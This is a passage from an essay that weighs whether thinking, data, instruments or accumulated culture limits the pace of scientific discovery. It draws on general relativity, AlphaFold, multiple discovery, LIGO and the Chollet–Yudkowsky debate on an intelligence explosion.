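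The weak part of Yudkowsky's argument is his statement that Einstein got through the whole chain of reasoning without any mistake that experiments had to correct. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction that the Sun would bend passing starlight by an angle that physicists now put at 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His final theory gives 1.75, twice as much. Astronomers tried to measure the effect at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and the war prevented them from getting usable results. Successful measurements would have shown that Einstein's prediction was wrong by a factor of two.

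The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the orbit, and Newton's theory left 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century of this motion unexplained. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried to explain it in 1913, using the draft theory Einstein had written with Grossmann. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had the Sun's mass wrong by a factor of ten. The correct result for the draft theory was 18. Einstein kept quiet about the 18 and kept the theory, and Janssen and Renn call this "perfectly rational", since a theory that explains part of a gap has not failed outright. In November 1915 his final equations gave 43. Ten days after announcing this, he listed the old value of 18 among his reasons for giving up the draft theory.

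Observation did help Einstein abandon a wrong approach, but it was a single number that astronomers had published decades earlier. That supports Yudkowsky's broader point more than it weakens it. However, the number came from a century and a half of timing Mercury as it crossed the Sun.

Mercury also shows why the same reasoning can succeed once and fail the next time. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said. In 1859 he explained Mercury's motion by another unseen planet, called Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. Astronomers could not tell from the orbits alone that Uranus's motion required a new planet and Mercury's a new law of gravity, so they had to look with telescopes.

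People also disagree about which part of Einstein's work was hard. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. If he is right about present systems, they are limited by their intelligence and not by the data, which had been available since Newton.

The test came at the eclipse of May 1919. Two British expeditions photographed stars near the darkened Sun, one from Sobral in Brazil and the other from the island of Principe, off West Africa. The candidate values for the bending of starlight were zero, 0.87 and 1.75 arcseconds. The Sobral measurement was 1.98 ± 0.12 and the Principe measurement 1.61 ± 0.30. The Principe figure is about two and a half error bars from 0.87, which is only suggestive. The Sobral figure is nine error bars from 0.87 and two from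 1.75. Astronomers at the time usually quoted "probable errors", which are about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but even after that conversion the Sobral figure is about six standard deviations from 0.87.

*Einstein's Speed* says that the 1919 eclipse measurement was too imprecise and favoured Einstein "essentially by luck". Many people have believed this since 1980, when the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour objected that the astronomers had thrown out a third set of photographs, taken with a second telescope at Sobral, which gave a result near half the value Einstein predicted. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reanalysed the data and found the 1919 analysis sound and the 1980 one in error. They also note that it was the team under the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, that rejected the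 photographs, and not Arthur Eddington, whom critics accuse of bias. The second telescope had lost its focus just before the eclipse, possibly from the heat of the Sun.

Astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the 1919 eclipse plates from Sobral by machine in 1979. The good plates gave a light deflection of 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds, as *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) reports, and the rejected ones gave about 1.55, with a wide error. Better analysis had recovered a useful result from data that the original team could not trust. Nobody can do the same for the Principe plates, because most of them disappeared after Eddington's death.

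Counting from 1907, general relativity took about eight years of mostly thinking, then four years of waiting for the eclipse results. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast thinker would have finished in a third of the time. Tripling the pace across all of physics would be an enormous gain, which counts against the sceptics. But people keep using Einstein as the example because his project had a much larger share of pure thought than most projects in most sciences, so faster thinking would speed those up less.

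Physicists who want to do the same for quantum gravity, a theory joining Einstein's to quantum mechanics, have less data to work with. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that string theory and loop quantum gravity are already elaborate frameworks, and that no experiment yet picks one of them, if either is right. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added a proposal he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for the entropy of black holes. Reactions were mixed. Even if the mathematics holds up, these results can't show that the proposal is better than its rivals, because any serious candidate has to recover Einstein's equations and nobody has ever measured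 the entropy of a black hole.

### Protein folding

In the story that Kelly quoted as fantasy in 2008, an AI solves protein folding along the way. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Biologists had known since the 1960s that the sequence of the chain largely determines the shape, but working out the shape from the sequence remained difficult. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most single proteins with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods.

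Existing data were enough to solve the problem of predicting protein structures. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in the laboratory, opened in 1971 with seven entries, and AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000. At a commonly estimated $100,000 per structure, those would have cost about $17 billion to determine. AlphaFold also used huge collections of protein sequences from many species. When two positions in a protein chain touch, they often change together over evolution, so the sequences contain information about the protein's shape. Biologists collected most of those sequences for purposes other than predicting structures.

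Sceptics can fairly point out that AlphaFold came after half a century of measurement, but the timing helps the proponents. In the contest that biologists hold every two years to test predictions of protein structure, the best median score on the hardest targets was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, and AlphaFold scored 87 in 2020. The archive of known structures grew by only about a third in those years. The change was mostly in the method, together with the computing power to run it. A team that built an open copy of AlphaFold later retrained it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, and it lost surprisingly little accuracy.

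A better reasoner could quite likely have achieved much of AlphaFold's result several years earlier, though this is a guess. By 2008 the archive already held more than 50,000 protein structures, which seems like enough, but the sequence collections were far smaller, and AlphaFold does badly on proteins with few known relatives. Even a superintelligence could not have achieved the result in 1975, when the archive held only a few dozen entries.

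AlphaFold also solved a narrower problem than "cracking protein folding" suggests. It predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the chain folds into it, and it is poor at predicting how a single mutation will affect the protein's stability. The archive contains little data on either. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) count AlphaFold among systems that can be remarkably accurate without giving clear theoretical understanding. That may not matter to someone designing a drug, because they need the shape.

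Sometimes the data are good enough and the learner falls short. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes researchers who trained a model of the same general type as those behind chatbots on the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. The model predicted orbits well, but the force law the researchers recovered from it made no physical sense. Newton had worked out the law from much the same kind of data. So a failure to find something in existing data does not prove that it isn't there, and sceptics who cite the failures of current AI systems should allow for this.

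### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two areas of research in the way Beam describes, using only a library. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. One set of articles reported that their blood tended to be thicker than normal and its platelets stickier. Another set reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky, and relaxed blood vessels. The two sets hardly cited each other, and Swanson could find no article that connected them. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

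Three years later, physicians in Albany, New York, published a controlled trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil for 17 weeks. Among patients with the primary form of the syndrome, which has no underlying disease, those on fish oil could stand cold water for longer before an attack began. The researchers could no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 patients on fish oil at one or more of the early follow-up visits, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. In groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not improve. No large trial has since settled whether fish oil works, and it is not a standard treatment.

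So Swanson's hypothesis was good enough to be worth a trial and may be partly right. His next one, in 1988, did somewhat better. It linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, again by connecting separate sets of articles. In a 1996 trial of 81 patients, attacks fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo. Another trial that year found no benefit, but in 2012 American neurologists rated magnesium as probably effective for prevention.

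Both cases show that published papers can hold useful connections that nobody has drawn, and that one person with patience can find them. They don't show how often such connections turn out to be right. People remember fish oil and magnesium because trials gave them some support, and it is hard to know how many similar links would have failed. A system that had read every medical paper could propose thousands of such links. If most were as uncertain as fish oil, reading the papers would only help researchers choose which to test first, and each test would still need patients, capsules and several months.

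## Instruments, timing and who makes discoveries

Swanson needed only a library, but most discoveries also need equipment. Some sceptics argue that the timing of a discovery depends largely on when the necessary tools and earlier results become available, not on who is working on the problem. If so, a much better mind would mostly make discoveries a little sooner than somebody else would have, and would then have to wait for the next instrument.

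### New tools and what follows them

According to *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026), the historian Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1960s that new laboratory tools and techniques often come before theories and shape them. The telescope is a good example. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes in 1608, and by the end of 1611 observers in England, Italy and Germany had independently seen spots on the Sun.

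Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, counts 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize up to 2022, of which 149 were themselves methods or tools. He identifies ten tools that each helped to produce at least four later prize-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the laser and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small sample of DNA millions of times. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), also by Krauss, covers more than 750 major discoveries. It reports that findings usually attributed to luck, such as X-rays, tend to follow soon after a new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

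The X-ray example is weaker than it looks. Physicists had glass discharge tubes capable of producing X-rays from the 1870s. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, accidentally made an X-ray photograph of two coins and put it aside. He realised what it was only after Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays more than five years later. The tube was not new by then, but the idea of looking for rays outside it was fairly new, since Röntgen was following up experiments that Philipp Lenard had published shortly before.

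Such delays are hard to see in a sample of successes. To learn how quickly tools lead to discoveries, a researcher would also have to count the years in which people had the tool and found nothing. Krauss's definition of a tool is also very broad. *Redefining the scientific method* reports that every major discovery used some sophisticated method or instrument, and that 62% used statistical methods. But statistics consists almost entirely of thought, so its importance is weak evidence that thinking is not the bottleneck.

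*The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than three million papers. The share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, and the rise sped up sharply around 1990, when computers became cheap. The paper concludes that the supply of new methods determines how fast science progresses. The data show a large change in what scientists publish, but the conclusion has the same problem, because the methods counted include new algorithms, which someone has to think of.

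It can be unclear whether observation or theory came first in a discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) tries to sort Nobel discoveries by this order. In one case, observations prompted a theory, which later experiments confirmed. The paper classifies it as theory first because the prize committee had not rewarded the original observations.

### Multiple discovery

The main evidence that individuals matter little is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same finding. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 cases. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, they ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Kelly takes the same view in The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable*. He claims that most discoveries and inventions were made independently by more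 than one person, and he treats the people who make them as interchangeable.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily, and he pointed out that the idea itself had been discovered independently more than once. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The second condition means that the supply of thinkers can still be the bottleneck.

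Some entries on these lists were neither simultaneous nor independent. Ogburn and Thomas give five claimants to the steamboat, but the Marquis de Jouffroy ran his in 1783 and Robert Fulton ran his in 1807, after learning about several earlier boats. A more serious problem is that the lists can't include discoveries that nobody made. Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed how much that matters.

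Suppose that many people could make a certain finding, that each has a small chance of doing so, and that their chances are independent. The number of people who make it then roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability of exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

If the number of people who independently make each possible finding follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a given finding is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability of exactly one discoverer is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. So 42% of the findings that people make would be multiples (26.4 out of 63.2), even though people miss more than a third of the findings within their reach. A long record of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with a shortage of thinking.

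The last column of the table shows how many more findings people would make if the average number of discoverers doubled, for instance because twice as many equally able people were trying.

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody finds it | One discoverer | Two or more | Multiples among findings made | Findings after doubling μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% | 1.9 times as many |
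| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% | 1.05 times as many |

Extra thinking adds little only if multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, are the norm. Simonton's collection had 579 multiples, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 18 had four. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.7 closely matches these counts, giving about 452, 106 and 18, but it would also mean that people miss half of the findings within reach.

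However, nobody can check that half. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process, adding complications such as people hearing about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. We therefore cannot tell from lists of multiples how much is being missed, which is the identifiability problem again.

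The share of all findings that are multiples is a more useful measure, and Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people were on average halfway through a project, that suggests about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where almost every team deposits its results in the Protein Data Bank before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. These figures are far below what Kelly's "most" would require, and closest to the first row of the table.

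But the first row probably exaggerates how many findings would be missed. Once one team reports a structure, others have little reason to work it out again, so the 2.9% covers only teams that were working at about the same time. Clancy estimates that without the first team, if somebody else had a 2–3% chance of making the finding each year, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody made it within 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance would fall to 12%.

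Clancy thinks important ideas are closer to the 10% figure. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. So extra intelligence might lead to famous results only a few years sooner, but also to many lesser ones that would otherwise take decades. Some of those would turn out to matter a great deal, because people often can't tell in advance which results will be important.

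The Cold War is a partial test. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart for decades, and mathematicians need very little equipment. Clancy cites Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. Too few Americans had been thinking about that kind of problem, though they had enough instruments and intelligence. It is less clear how much the separation held back mathematics as a whole, since the reunion had no obvious effect on the number of papers or how often people cited them.

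### The collider and the Higgs boson

Kelly uses particle physics as his example of a field whose questions need an instrument to answer. He wrote in The Technium that even if the smartest physicists became a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

Physicists can work out new and correct ideas before they have the instrument that confirms them, as the history of the Higgs boson shows. In 1964 three groups independently published a mechanism that could give mass to certain particles, and Peter Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, found such a particle 48 years later, in 2012.

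Theorists could not tell by reasoning alone whether the Higgs boson existed. Other theories explained the same facts without it, and the theory that included it did not predict its mass. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle and measured its mass at about 133 times that of a proton. Supersymmetry, a theory that also looked good on paper, predicts a second family of particles. Many theorists expected the collider to find them, but it has not found any after more than a decade of collisions.

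Kelly is therefore right that physicists needed the experiment to know the answer, but wrong about how much useful thinking they could do without it. The thinking also improved the experiment. In 1977 theorists calculated that if the Higgs boson did not appear below a certain energy, something else new would have to, so the designers knew roughly how powerful a collider they needed.

### Discoveries that came late

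If discoveries arrived when the tools were ready, there should be few cases where everything was available and nobody acted. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, discusses such cases. It describes how the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest date people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Most came fairly soon after that date. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and a light enough engine would have made powered flight possible in the late 1880s.

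This favours the sceptics, but a lag of fifteen years still matters. Modern technologies depend on long chains of earlier inventions, and if each invention in a chain came fifteen years late, a mind that removed the lags would save fifteen years per invention. If the aeroplane were the only late invention, removing its lag would bring forward everything that depends on it by fifteen years in total. Potter's list also contains only inventions that somebody eventually made.

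The list includes some inventions that came very late, such as the stethoscope, reinforced concrete and general anaesthesia. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print in 1800 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery, and chemists had known how to make ether for about three centuries when Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, first operated on a patient under it in 1842. Several people tried anaesthesia within a few years of each other. The dentist Horace Wells had a tooth out under laughing gas in 1844, and another dentist, William Morton, demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. A historian who looked only at the 1840s would see a multiple discovery, conclude that anaesthesia was inevitable and miss that it had been possible for generations.

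That suggests a shortage of ideas, or at least of people willing to act on them, but there are other explanations. Ether can kill, and doctors had no reliable way to control the dose. Surgery was also rare, partly because so many patients died of infection afterwards, so demand may have been small. *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, published on The Roots of Progress, argues that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. Its author, Jason Crawford, adds on the same site that anyone who calls an invention late has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay.

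The afterglow of the Big Bang is a clearer example, because some of the evidence had already been published. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar reported that certain molecules between the stars behaved as if they were at 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. In 1948 the physicists Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a hot early universe should have left radiation at about 5 degrees, but nobody connected the two results. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson accidentally detected the radiation as unexplained noise in an antenna at Bell Labs. Physicists now put its temperature at 2.7 degrees.

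A system that had read everything and took Alpher and Herman seriously could have suggested the link in 1948. But intelligence may not have been what people lacked, since few physicists then thought the Big Bang worth pursuing. The accidental discovery of the cosmic microwave background also fits the instruments-first view. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, notes that several major discoveries in radio astronomy came from people who were looking for something else, or for nothing in particular, and that the designers of big telescopes rarely foresaw what the telescopes would become known for.

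### Whether the same people keep making discoveries

Amodei agrees that tools matter but draws the opposite conclusion. In a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* quoted on the blog Brothers Judd, he writes that a surprisingly large share of progress in biology has come from a "truly tiny number of discoveries", often broad measurement tools. The essay adds that very few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill rather than random search. If discovery were closer to random search, slow experiments would be the more likely limit.

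Frederick Sanger is about the best example of repeated success in science. He won one Nobel Prize for working out the sequence of a protein and another for a method of sequencing DNA. But success also brings money, students and equipment, so a lucky first discovery could make a second one more likely. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. A 2018 study of Dutch research grants measured part of this effect by comparing young scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed. Their applications had nearly identical scores, yet the winners collected more than twice as much funding over the next eight years.

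Winning more funding doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries, though. A similar 2019 comparison of American health scientists found that applicants who narrowly missed a grant and stayed in science later published more highly cited papers than those who narrowly won one. Perhaps the weaker of the unsuccessful applicants had dropped out, though the researchers tried to correct for that. The Matthew effect on funding seems real, but it may explain less of scientists' repeated success than sceptics think.

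Most of the people behind the ten tools Krauss studied were little known and had made no major discovery before. Five were not professors, and three published the tool as part of their doctoral work. Most of the tools cost less than $1,000 in today's money to develop, excluding salaries and the laboratory around them. The lack of earlier successes and large budgets counts against both the Matthew effect and Amodei's picture of a few repeat discoverers. But Krauss has only ten cases and no comparison with the many unknown researchers who built nothing important, so his evidence can't settle whether the toolmakers were unusually skilled or unusually lucky.

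Amodei also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeated sequences in 1987, and the editing tool came in 2012. The delay is much shorter by Crawford's test, because biologists recognised what the sequences were for only around 2005, when they had enough virus genomes to find matches, and identified one of the essential components in 2011. Smarter researchers might have saved some of those 25 years, but probably not all of them.

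### Designing an instrument and building it

The proponents' best reply to the instruments-first view is that instruments are products of thought. Kary Mullis conceived of PCR in 1983 by combining things biochemists already had: an enzyme that copies DNA, short strands to mark where copying should start, and heat to separate the two halves of the molecule. A group in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described much the same scheme in 1971. Biologists could not easily choose the short strands until they could read DNA sequences, which became practical in 1977, and this explains part of the delay. The equipment was cheap, so the remaining six years look like a shortage of thinking. If most important tools were like PCR, sceptics could not treat instruments as a separate limit, since better minds would produce the instruments sooner.

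But some of them are nothing like PCR. *Big and Small* (2010) plots the Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy by date and by the size of the instrument or team. It shows large facilities becoming more important over time, although the sizes are the author's rough judgement. In 1972 the physicist Rainer Weiss worked out how to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted in 1916, by bouncing laser light between distant mirrors. Construction of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) began in 1994. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. Engineers then spent about five years making them more sensitive, and the detectors picked up a wave in 2015.

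Much of the time between 1972 and 1994 went on securing funding for LIGO and learning how to make it work, and better thinking could have shortened both. A cleverer team might also have skipped the first detectors and built the more sensitive ones straight away, though the engineers learned a lot from running the first pair. Either way, somebody had to lay four-kilometre vacuum tubes in Washington State and Louisiana, pump out the air, hang the mirrors, and then wait for gravitational waves from colliding black holes to reach Earth.

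## Accumulated knowledge and culture

The engineers who built LIGO inherited lasers, vacuum pumps and Einstein's equations. Chollet based his 2017 case against an intelligence explosion on this kind of inheritance. He argued that most of what looks like the power of the human mind comes from civilisation, so a machine with a better brain would gain much less than people expect.

### Chollet's argument in five steps

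Yudkowsky quotes most of the essay in his reply for MIRI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is specific to a situation. The human brain suits a human body and human problems, and Chollet doubted that one in an octopus's body would last more than a few days.
2. People keep most of their ability outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read.
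3. A better brain therefore gains little unless its surroundings improve too. If brains decided everything, people with very high IQs would solve the famous open problems and take over the world, and they don't.
4. Any system that improves itself runs into new limits. When one part gets better, some other part starts to hold the whole back.
5. Civilisation is already a system of this kind, and its problem-solving has improved roughly linearly. AI will join the process, which will carry on at about the same pace.

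Chollet compared a scientist's own thinking to a single transistor on a chip. Crivello quotes the passage in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* and disputes it.

### Whether intelligence can be general

Chollet supported the first step with the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in the theory of search and learning. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. He concluded from this that general intelligence does not exist.

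Yudkowsky answers with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this case, puts the probability of heads after M heads and N tails at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who always predicts heads with 73% probability will do slightly better than Laplace's rule if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but terribly if it lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule gets close to the truth in both cases within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin repeatedly lands heads, tails, tails, a person does better than Laplace's rule by noticing the cycle, because the rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads.

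Some methods are more general than others, meaning they do well in more kinds of world. This doesn't show up in the theorem because it averages over all possible sequences equally, and almost all sequences have no pattern. In a world without patterns, a thousand heads in a row would not make the next head any more likely. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem has little bearing on the world people live in. But in his coin example, Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get a good estimate. Flipping a coin that many times is quick, but it would take a very long time if each flip took a mouse's lifetime.

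Chollet has since abandoned this step. In June 2024 he told the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll that "we are general intelligence". That month he also described general intelligence to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, as the ability to master any skill quickly from very little data. He had built a test of it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles need almost no knowledge and are new to whoever takes it.

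Chollet's later definition of intelligence, the ability to get a lot out of a little data, is a problem for the bottleneck argument. By that definition, a more intelligent scientist needs fewer experiments, so the slowness of experiments matters less. Chollet avoids this problem only if people already use data about as well as possible, as he claimed in the 2026 posts in which he compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder.

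Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, disputes that claim with the theorem Chollet used in 2017. He argues that since no method is best at everything, the human mind can be near the optimum only for the kinds of problem its evolution prepared it for. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because the theorem averages over worlds that don't exist. Towell's second argument, which is better, is that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but it doesn't let anyone consider them together. He gives AlphaFold as a system that works on thousands of interacting parts at a time. Chollet counts such systems among the external tools that people already have. Biologists get the protein structures either way, so the dispute is partly about whom to credit.

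### Brains and culture

For almost every step in the essay, Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and each is one small part of an ecology. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never walk on the Moon.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans is a good objection to any argument that claims to rule out large gaps in ability, but it is weaker as a measure of what brains alone can do. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for about 98% of that time they had no writing. The gap between chimpanzees and early humans came with a difference in brains, but an astronaut can do more than an early human almost entirely because of the knowledge and culture people accumulated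 afterwards.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Two-year-olds have most of their development ahead of them, so adults may still reason better than chimpanzees. But the result suggests that much of the human advantage begins as an ability to copy others.

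In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive in most places on inherited know-how, and that individual cleverness rarely makes up for its absence. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned that the local people ate nardoo, a fern, but they apparently skipped part of the preparation that makes it safe, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it.

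Chollet's example of feral children fits that picture, but it is poor evidence. Most had suffered severe neglect, and some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned. Yudkowsky also points out that the visual cortex fails to develop properly without light in infancy, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. There was no selection pressure for brains to develop without something that was always present.

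In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never said a word. A human brain without culture and a chimpanzee's brain with it both fall far short of a human brain with culture, as one would expect if brains and culture are complements. In that case step 2 is true, but step 3 doesn't follow from it, because a better brain may be more useful when there is more culture to draw on.

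An argument in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) supports the same conclusion. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should keep enlarging it only while each increase adds enough surviving offspring to make up for the extra energy used. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Yudkowsky infers that the marginal return to brain size was rising over that period, presumably because improvements in the brain's "software" made each addition more useful.

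Human brains may instead have grown because cooking and better hunting made food easier to get, so that a big brain was easier to feed but no more useful than before. Or they may have grown because there was more and more to learn from other people, as Henrich thinks, in which case the rising returns depended on culture. Evolution also selects for having offspring, not for making discoveries. So the fossils are evidence against the idea that brains had reached a point of sharply diminishing returns, but they don't show how much faster someone with a bigger brain would do physics.

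A machine can plainly acquire human culture, which is the more practical question for AI. Chollet expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, dropped into a human body in the modern world, would probably do no better than a smart person. Language models, however, start by learning from much of the written record, not from one lifetime's experience. In 2024 he made the reverse of his essay's complaint, that these models had the culture but lacked the mind. He told Carroll that they are like GitHub, a huge public collection of computer programs, while intelligence is like the programmer, who knows far less but can write something new.

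That description is now out of date in one respect. Chollet told Patel he doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Solving ARC's puzzles is not the same as doing science, and o3 had trained on ARC's public examples. But step 2 is no longer a reason to expect little from a system that combines some ability to handle new problems with most of what people have written down.

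Another result from Henrich's field favours the proponents more directly. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. The sample is small, and other researchers have disputed whether the pattern holds generally. But if culture builds up faster where more people can learn from one another, millions of AI copies in constant contact ought to build it up quickly.

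### Geniuses, Go and a crowd at chess

In a partly sympathetic response to Chollet, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence. He mentioned William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in low-paid clerical jobs. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, answered Chollet's claim about high-IQ people by asking, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

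The psychologist Lewis Terman followed about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs from the 1920s onwards, and none of them won a Nobel Prize in science. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom his tests had excluded, both did. This is weak evidence against IQ, though people often cite it, because Nobel winners are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably include none even if each member were a hundred times more likely than average to win. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since 1971, provides better evidence. Even among the top 1%, those with higher scores at age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents. So greater ability still helps near the top of the human range, although it doesn't follow that greater ability would make a takeover of the world possible.

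Yudkowsky's main point is that the range of human intelligence is narrow for a genetic reason. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Because each child gets a fresh mixture of its parents' genes, the combination would keep breaking up, and selection could hardly favour it. Complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein had the same mental machinery as everyone else, slightly better tuned. His successes and failures are therefore weak evidence of what a mind a hundred times larger, running different software, could do.

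I think this succeeds against step 3, but it shows only that the absence of all-powerful geniuses is weak evidence that superhuman minds would be weak. To argue that they would be strong, Yudkowsky needs a case in which a machine went beyond the human range, and he uses AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had been improving their Go for more than two thousand years, and Yudkowsky notes that no human, not even John von Neumann, could have rediscovered what they had learned alone and then beaten the masters. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human ways of reasoning and doing science in the same way.

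AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At two hours a game, day and night, that would take a person more than 1,100 years. The program needed this enormous amount of experience and could get it quickly because a computer can simulate Go exactly, with very little computation. The rules are complete and the winner is always clear. Mathematics with a program that checks proofs comes fairly close to this, but disease research does not, because nobody knows the full rules a disease follows.

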